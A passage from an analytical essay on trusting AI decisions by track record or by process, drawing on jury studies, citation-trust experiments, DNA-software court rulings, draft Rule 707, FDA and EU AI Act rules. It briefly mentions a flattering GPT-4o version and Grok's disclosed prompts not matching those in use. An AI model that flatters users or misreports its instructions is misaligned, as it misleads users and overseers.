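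| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The most accurate system got 86% and 92% of the votes in the medical cases, but only 25% in recruitment and 22% in criminal justice.

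In the medical cases, jurors wrote that accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors who favoured explanations thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find. For example, a rejected applicant who learns that the job required a driving licence can get one. A stroke patient, however, can do little with an account of how the system read the scan.

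The German respondents, by contrast, treated policing and medicine much alike. One likely reason is that the burglary algorithm only told the police which areas to watch, and its transparency was for the police or experts. The jurors were considering decisions about individuals and explanations given to those individuals. The jurors' votes fit both the independent claim and Lazar's contrast between medicine and the courts.

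Thirty-six people are too few to represent England, and the juries didn't agree on everything. On recruitment, Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. The evidence they heard may also have influenced their votes. One juror cited a witness who said that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. But the difference between 31 votes and 8 is far too large to be due to chance.

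### Appeals, bad outcomes and wrong criteria

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested how people judge an algorithm's decision when it goes against someone. They ran nine online surveys in which people read 20 to 30 short scenarios about companies' algorithms, such as one that decides which insurance claims to pay. The scenarios randomly varied the outcome of the decision, the information the algorithm had used and the safeguards the company offered. People rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, using a slider from −100 to +100.

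In a survey that varied the outcome and the safeguards, a bad outcome lowered the rating by about 27 points. Offering an appeal raised it by about 8 points, compared with only notifying people that a computer had made the decision. An annual outside audit raised it by about 3 points, and an impact assessment, which many proposed laws would require, lowered it by nearly 5.

Other surveys included scenarios in which the algorithm had partly relied on the person's race or on the day of the week. Using race led to a drop of 40 to 47 points, and using the day of the week led to a drop of 23 to 35. In these surveys, an appeal added less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

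People seem to think, with good reason, that a right of appeal can't make up for a decision made on the wrong grounds. But they learned about those grounds only from the scenario. A real claimant whose postcode counted against them would see only a refusal and an offer of appeal, and might rate the decision fairly well.

People's ratings of fairness also depend heavily on whether the outcome favours them. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, showed 929 people scenarios in which an AI system shared out resources. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people found the system fair, trusted it, accepted its decision and would use it. They found evidence against an overall effect of transparency. If people call a process fair mainly because it gave them what they wanted, their opinion is weak evidence that the process is fair.

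### Links that few people open

Chatbot users rarely see an audit or an appeals process, but they often see citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people got answers without citations. Others got one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions.

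Citations raised trust by about 0.39 points, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Ratings were about 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. That leaves random citations only about 0.13 points above no citations, a difference that could be chance, although Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random.

People rarely checked the citations, which is a better reason to believe the claim. They could see where a citation led only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. When they didn't, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one, so if relevant citations raised trust in those cases, random ones must have too. Much of the 0.27-point gap was probably due to chance differences between the two groups of people.

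People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may not have lowered their trust, since they may have checked because they were already suspicious. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, supports that explanation. People who trusted the AI more followed its advice more and used the underlying evidence less. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

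For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people in the US and registered their analysis plan in advance. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated each answer on a seven-point scale. Everyone saw the same text for each answer, but the researchers varied what appeared with it.

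Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points, a very small increase on the scale used. Trust was no lower when the researchers replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one, though most of the links still worked. They call the effect a "veneer of rigor". Google's own answer about fighting inflation already contained a bad citation, to an article on how governments fight deflation.

Highlighting uncertain statements lowered trust by 0.16 points. Li and Aral conclude that showing a system's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't quite support this, because everyone in this group saw doubtful statements highlighted in orange. Some also saw well-supported statements in green, but nobody saw only green. The researchers had also found conflicting evidence about the orange statements, so a careful reader should have trusted those answers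 less.

Even so, a company that only wants people to trust its answers has a reason to add links and hide doubts. Links are easy to add, and Goldman's test for a second expert applies to them too. If a company attaches links to every answer, true or false, the presence of links is no evidence that an answer is true, and only the contents of the linked pages can help a reader judge it.

### When citations help

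The design of citations affects whether people use them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine AI systems and found that they often served as static decoration rather than tools for checking.

Better-designed signs of process can help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a window showing the steps behind a claim about a dataset. People with these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who got no explanation.

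*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence, and the results were more mixed. People said they trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but how much they relied on the AI did not change significantly. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

Experts can use sources well and still be misled by them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors questions to answer alone. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether any source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

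The AI was right on 93% of the questions where at least two of three doctors found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others, so it was sensible for doctors to rely on the AI more when a source seemed to support it. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 if no source seemed to support the AI, and only 8 times out of 23 if one did.

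These numbers are small, and the doctors weren't randomly assigned to good or bad sources. Some may have seen support in a source because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. Either way, a source that seemed to support the answer was most dangerous when the doctor should have been able to catch the error from their own knowledge.

### Learning from experience

People might not need citations if they could learn from experience which systems are usually right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether they can. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI model, and could change their answers. On the researchers' instructions, a helpful model always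 argued for the right answer and an unhelpful model always argued for the wrong one.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one, which was always wrong, 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and the researchers found no real difference between the two.

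People also tended to rely heavily on a model at first and less once it proved wrong, rather than rely on it more as it proved right. In the experiment comparing AI and human advisors, participants trusted the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, people got only 47% of them right, which is no better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against. People might notice bad advice sooner on a subject they know. But they often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and someone rarely tells them afterwards whether it was right. Goldman describes the same difficulty for laypeople trying to judge experts by their past records.

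A published accuracy figure could take the place of feedback. *First Impressions* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues, who had laypeople use a model to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy people observed affected people's trust in the model. A stated figure can therefore help people who cannot check answers, but it can also mislead them, as the tenancy system's overall score would mislead a tenant with a rare question.

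### Whether acceptance makes a system legitimate

These experiments measure what people prefer and believe, and people can be wrong about both. Nearly half of the participants who received no feedback took the advice of a model that was always wrong. Martin and Waldman state that measuring perceived legitimacy is not a defence of using algorithms to make decisions about people.

Legitimacy, unlike truth, arguably depends partly on acceptance. If patients understand that an accurate system can't provide reasons for its answers and still want it, a regulator that bans it to protect them is overriding their choice.

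This reply is relevant to the independent claim but not to whether an answer is true. Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, but their approval didn't make its answers more accurate.

Acceptance also carries more weight when people know what they are accepting. The jurors spent five days on their question. König and colleagues kept respondents who averaged at least five seconds per choice and passed the other checks. That minimum is reasonable for a survey, but five seconds is not much time to decide whether to give up a safeguard. Someone who accepts an answer because of a link they never opened knows even less about what they are accepting.

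It also matters who does the accepting. A householder may be willing to give up outside scrutiny of a burglary algorithm that sends extra patrols to someone else's street. The people on that street might want to keep it, and Estlund's standard would require a justification they could accept too, even if most of the town had voted for the algorithm.

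## What courts, medical regulators and AI laws require

Residents rarely get to vote on the software their police force buys. Public bodies, companies and lawmakers decide for them, and they can base their decisions on either process legitimacy or track record.

### Two ways to deploy a chatbot

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about their rights. If the city judged the chatbot mainly by its track record, it would first have it draft answers for housing officers to check, and would let it reply to tenants directly only after enough drafts had proved correct. The city would keep grading a sample of answers and limit the chatbot to the kinds of question it had passed tests on. It would also test again after every update, because earlier results apply only to the version tested.

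Suppose the chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong. After each update, officers grade 400 answers and withdraw the update if they find 13 or more errors. They would withdraw about 6% of updates that leave the error rate unchanged and about 81% of those that double it to 4%. At ten minutes an answer, each round of grading takes about 67 hours, so monthly updates would take up nearly half of one officer's working time.

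This policy suits tenants with common questions and companies whose systems are accurate but secret. It helps the houseboat tenant much less, because questions like theirs may come up only twice a year.

A city that puts process first would ask the vendor to document the chatbot's data and instructions, and would have an outsider audit them. It would name an official who answers for the chatbot, let tenants appeal to a person, and make somebody pay for harm. These requirements cost money for lawyers, auditors and appeals staff, which a large vendor can afford more easily than a small one. A volunteer group with a better chatbot might be shut out because it has nobody the city could sue. As with source B, appeals would correct only the mistakes that people notice and dispute.

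Liability is part of the process-first policy, but it gives the vendor a reason to care about its track record. If a harmful answer costs the vendor $5,000 on average, the expected cost per answer is 50 cents when one answer in 10,000 is harmful and $5 when one in 1,000 is. An insurer would want to know the rate of harmful answers before setting a premium, even if the city never asked for it.

### The Daubert factors

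US courts have had to choose between these grounds for decades, because a judge decides whether a jury may hear technical evidence at all. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case, and asks whether the method is generally accepted in its field. Some states still use it. Federal courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. *Daubert* lists five factors, and none of them is decisive. They apply to DNA software like this:

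| Factor | Ground | Question about DNA software |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Track record | Does it identify the right people in samples made up in a laboratory? |
| Error rate | Track record | How often does it link an innocent person to a sample? |
| Peer review and publication | Process | Have other specialists examined the method? |
| Standards | Process | Do analysts have to follow a written procedure? |
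| General acceptance | Either | Do forensic scientists rely on it, and why? |

General acceptance could belong to either ground, depending on what persuaded the people who accept the method. If they looked at test results, their acceptance is indirect evidence of its track record. If they followed one another, their acceptance adds little, for the reason Goldman gave about blind followers.

*Daubert* sets no rule for cases where the factors conflict. A judge may admit or exclude a well-tested method that hardly anybody outside the company that developed it has examined. Courts have had to make that choice about DNA software.

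### Source code or validation studies

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021) describes an April 2017 shooting in Jersey City in which two men fired into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and another man, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Traditional DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns didn't meet the criteria for that analysis.

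Samples like these may contain tiny amounts of DNA from several people. Some of a person's DNA may fail to show up, and stray DNA from somebody else may appear. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele uses a statistical model to allow for these problems. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the data if an unrelated stranger did instead. TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver.

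Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days about the program's reliability. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code. They were unwilling to rely on validation studies that Perlin had taken part in, and pointed out that none of these studies independently checked whether the code carried out the method correctly. The trial judge refused the request because the code was a trade secret.

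The appeal court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may have an expert inspect the code of novel DNA software under a protective order, which bars the expert from sharing the code. The court said that without access, Pickett would be left "blindly accepting the company's assertions". It told judges to weigh whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else relevant to the case.

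The court gave three examples of what inspection could reveal. Reviewers found significant errors in the code of a breathalyser that New Jersey police used. A 2017 review showed that a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner was unreliable and didn't work as intended. Its results had already been used in thousands of prosecutions. Analysts also found errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, that led to misleading results.

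Some of this is in dispute. Within two weeks, STRmix (2021) responded that briefs in the case had misstated facts about its program. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that Pickett's prosecutor asked the court to reconsider, partly because such software was already in wide use.

Five years later, a federal appeals court reached nearly the opposite result about the same program in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). According to FindLaw, the court relied on dozens of validation studies, a very low false positive rate and the program's broad use in forensic laboratories. Anderson also wanted the source code so that he could test the program himself. The National Law Review reports that the judges refused because independent testing by others was sufficient.

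The courts in Pickett and Anderson disagree about whether good test results can take the place of inspection, but differences between the cases partly explain their rulings. The Pickett court was deciding what the defence could see before a hearing on reliability, and it never ruled that the evidence was unreliable. The Anderson court had more years of testing to consider.

Validation studies can show that this software rarely implicates an innocent person, but they can't easily show that a reported ratio of a trillion shouldn't have been a billion. Laboratories can compare a sample with the DNA profiles of people who certainly didn't contribute to it. If the program's ratios are correct, at most one in a million of these people should get a ratio of a million or higher. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about three million comparisons without a ratio that high. For a ratio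 of a trillion, it would take about three trillion.

That gap may not matter much to a jury, since a billion to one is overwhelming too. An error that turned 5 into 500 would matter more, and laboratories can test for errors of that size on samples like the one in the case. Studies of cleaner samples with two contributors are weak evidence about a sample with four contributors and hardly any DNA.

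Reading the code also has limits, since a reviewer who finds a bug still has to run the program to learn whether the bug changes any results. But inspection under the protective order does the company little harm, while a wrong answer may send the defendant to prison for decades. The New Jersey rule therefore seems better, provided that a minor bug isn't enough to get sound evidence thrown out.

Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele evidence after a challenge, and nine appeals, all of which upheld its reliability. *Pickett* was about access, so it doesn't contradict them. But the rulings aren't independent tests, because later judges read earlier rulings. The New Jersey court compared such a chain of authority to a house of cards.

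Test results have also mattered a good deal in New Jersey. In the murder case against Paul Caneiro, prosecutors argued that the volume of ground-truth testing of STRmix "truly speaks for itself" and complained that most of the defence's experts had never tried the program. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) refused to exclude the STRmix evidence.

Older methods can face the same demand for evidence. Pease, Strauss and Goff (2026), in *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, report that New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously ordered a hearing in June on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable under the state's current standards. Courts have accepted fingerprints for about a century, but that is a track record only if somebody has measured how often examiners get a match wrong.

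### Proposed Rule 707

In all the DNA software cases, a human expert presented the program's results, so the usual rule on expert witnesses applied (Rule 702 or its state equivalent). It is less clear what happens when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. A police officer who can run a face-recognition program but doesn't know how it works might testify that it identified the defendant. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions another example the drafters had in mind, an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

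The federal judiciary's evidence committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It would hold AI output to the same standards as an expert's opinion, so the party offering it would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department voting against.

Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* how comments changed the draft. Some people wanted to require an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee preferred a compromise in which a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but a judge could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances".

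The draft's explanatory note tells judges what to look at:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether tests covered circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the other side have access to it;
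- whether the other side has learned enough about how and why the process works.

The second item is the reference class problem in legal language, and most of the others concern the production process.

The draft's note also covers cases where process and track record conflict. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its owner hasn't shown it to be reliable. But the owner can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing evidence such as validation studies that show a low error rate.

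A track record can't replace cross-examination. A lawyer can't press a program on a weak point in front of the jury, as they could a human expert. The note therefore suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Rule 707 is still a draft. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and agreed that the revised version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The committee then arranged a symposium for October, partly to ask whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

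LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association had called the rule redundant because existing rules cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, telling the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. If they are right, the delay mainly hurts defendants, who have to persuade each judge separately that Rule 702's standards should apply.

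### Software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many programs as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but only if the health professional using it can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The software must also work from medical information, give its recommendations to a health professional, and not analyse medical images or signals.

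Under the FDA's guidance on this review, the software or its labelling should state its purpose and intended patients, describe in plain language how it works and what data it rests on, and point out missing information about the patient. It should also summarise the studies that validated the software, so its track record is part of what the clinician reviews. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify, because the clinician has no time to check its output.

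The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

A program that recommends antibiotics with 90% accuracy, and shows the doctor the guideline and test results behind each choice, can go on sale without the FDA checking its error rate. A program that is 96% accurate but gives no reasons must go through device review. The exemption assumes that doctors will catch the first program's mistakes. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they will.

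The exemption covers only software for professionals. A program that gives patients the same advice, with the same guideline attached, doesn't qualify, because patients aren't assumed to be able to judge the basis for the advice.

For software that does count as a device, performance matters more. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs and reports a result without a doctor interpreting them. The FDA did not require its makers to explain how it classified each photograph. They ran a trial at ten primary care sites and agreed in advance that the program should detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87% and cleared 91%.

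Device regulators consider process as well as track record. Manufacturers must have a quality management system, keep records and report serious problems. Most AI devices also take a less demanding route than IDx-DR did. Their manufacturers show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial, so trust in the new product rests partly on the older one's record.

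Updates to a medical device cause the same difficulty that GPT-4o did. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. The plan states what the manufacturer will change, how it will test each new version and what score that version must reach. If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again. This is close to what the record-first city does, except that the manufacturer grades its own device's answers.

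### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further by letting an AI system act without a doctor. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. Patients answer the system's questions and pay about $4. Utah can allow this because a 2024 state law lets its AI office relax particular rules for a company that is testing a product.

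Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they take effect. After that, the system can renew medicines in that class by itself and passes difficult cases to a doctor. The company took out malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions.

The accuracy evidence Doctronic gave the state predated the pilot. The company had compared its system with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care visits and reported that their treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases, or all but about four. Their leading diagnoses agreed in only 81%. Treatment plans presumably agreed more often because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. Agreement doesn't show that either was right, but when reviewers examined the cases in which the diagnoses differed, they preferred the system's more often than the clinician's. Urgent care also differs from renewals, where the treatment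 is already settled and the danger lies in what has changed since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine.

The review stage gives the system a short record on the right kind of case. If doctors approve all 250 renewals in a class, the rule of three supports an error rate below 1.2%. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm a patient, the 250 cases have only about a 22% chance of including one. The doctors may also approve a renewal they should have questioned, especially after a long run of sound ones.

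Utah uses the system's record to decide when it may act alone, while the insurance and the exclusion of some medicines limit the damage if the record was misleading. If the two grounds conflicted, for instance because doctors couldn't tell why the system had approved an unusual renewal, a clean record of 250 would not oblige the state to let it continue. The pilot depends on the state's permission, which it can withdraw.

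### Licensing AI like a doctor

Some people want to make such arrangements permanent. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman and colleagues ask whether it is time to license AI systems that practise medicine, much as human clinicians are licensed. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the system.

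The comparison is appealing because a medical licence already combines process legitimacy and track record, without anyone inspecting the doctor's brain. Doctors build a record by passing exams and working under supervision for years. A board can then investigate complaints and take the licence away.

An exam is weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person. An examiner can ask a student 200 questions and infer a good deal about how the student would handle thousands of others, because people who can answer hard questions about the heart almost always know the easy ones and can tell when a patient is about to faint. That inference rests on long experience with human students. A model may answer the hard questions and fail at something no student would get wrong, so its exam has to test directly much of what an examiner could infer about a student.

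Licensing also depends on the licence holder staying much the same, but an update can replace a model overnight. Licensing boards would have to decide which updates need a new exam, much as the FDA does with its change plans.

Discipline also works differently for AI models. A careless doctor harms their own patients, while a fault in a widely used model may affect every clinic that uses it on the same day. Suspending the model would stop all the harm at once, but it would also leave the patients who rely on it without a service. A suspension can deter only the company, since the model has no career to lose. These differences don't rule out licensing, but a licence should bind the company as well as the system.

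### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, school admissions, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts, along with AI that acts as a safety component of regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life. Providers must test each system against measures set in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure, which makes sense for a law that covers both exam marking and crane safety, but it leaves providers to argue about what is appropriate.

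The list of process requirements is much longer. A provider must write technical documentation before selling the system, run a quality management system with named responsibilities, make the system keep logs, and monitor it after the sale. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to override or stop it and knowing that they may trust it too much. Anyone significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision.

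In the EU, a maker can't lawfully sell an AI system for hiring if it kept no documentation, even if the system is more accurate than any rival. A less accurate system with complete documentation can go on sale if its maker can defend that level of accuracy as appropriate. Whether a system can be sold therefore depends mostly on process. For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, and no outside body checks the documentation before the sale.

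These duties were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a job applicant in Europe has to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers must document the model, including how they tested it, and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. These rules set no minimum accuracy for the model's answers. If a general chatbot tells the woman on lisinopril that ibuprofen is safe for her, the Act's accuracy requirement doesn't cover that answer, though her country's consumer or liability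 law might.

### What the US government asks of vendors

The US federal government has used its buying power instead of a general law. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025, and that December the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued a memo telling agencies how to carry it out. Agencies that buy language models must include two principles in their contracts.

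The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

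The memo requires models to be truth-seeking but sets no test score that they have to reach. Vendors must mainly supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as details of training, test results, and the filters and instructions that shape answers. The order tells officials to avoid requiring vendors to hand over the model's weights, and lets vendors show neutrality by disclosing things like the system prompt.

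A track record alone would be a poor test of neutrality, as the two summaries of the high street dispute showed. But disclosed instructions help an agency only if they match the ones in use, and Grok's published prompts did not match.

The order's weak point is who judges neutrality. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is itself a position in a political dispute. A vendor whose model reports well-supported research on discrimination might satisfy the truth-seeking principle and still worry that an official would call the answer ideological. If an agency ends the contract over a breach that the vendor hasn't fixed in reasonable time, the vendor must pay for removing the model. A cautious vendor might therefore train its model to say less about such subjects, and the required documents wouldn't show how many true answers it had stopped giving.
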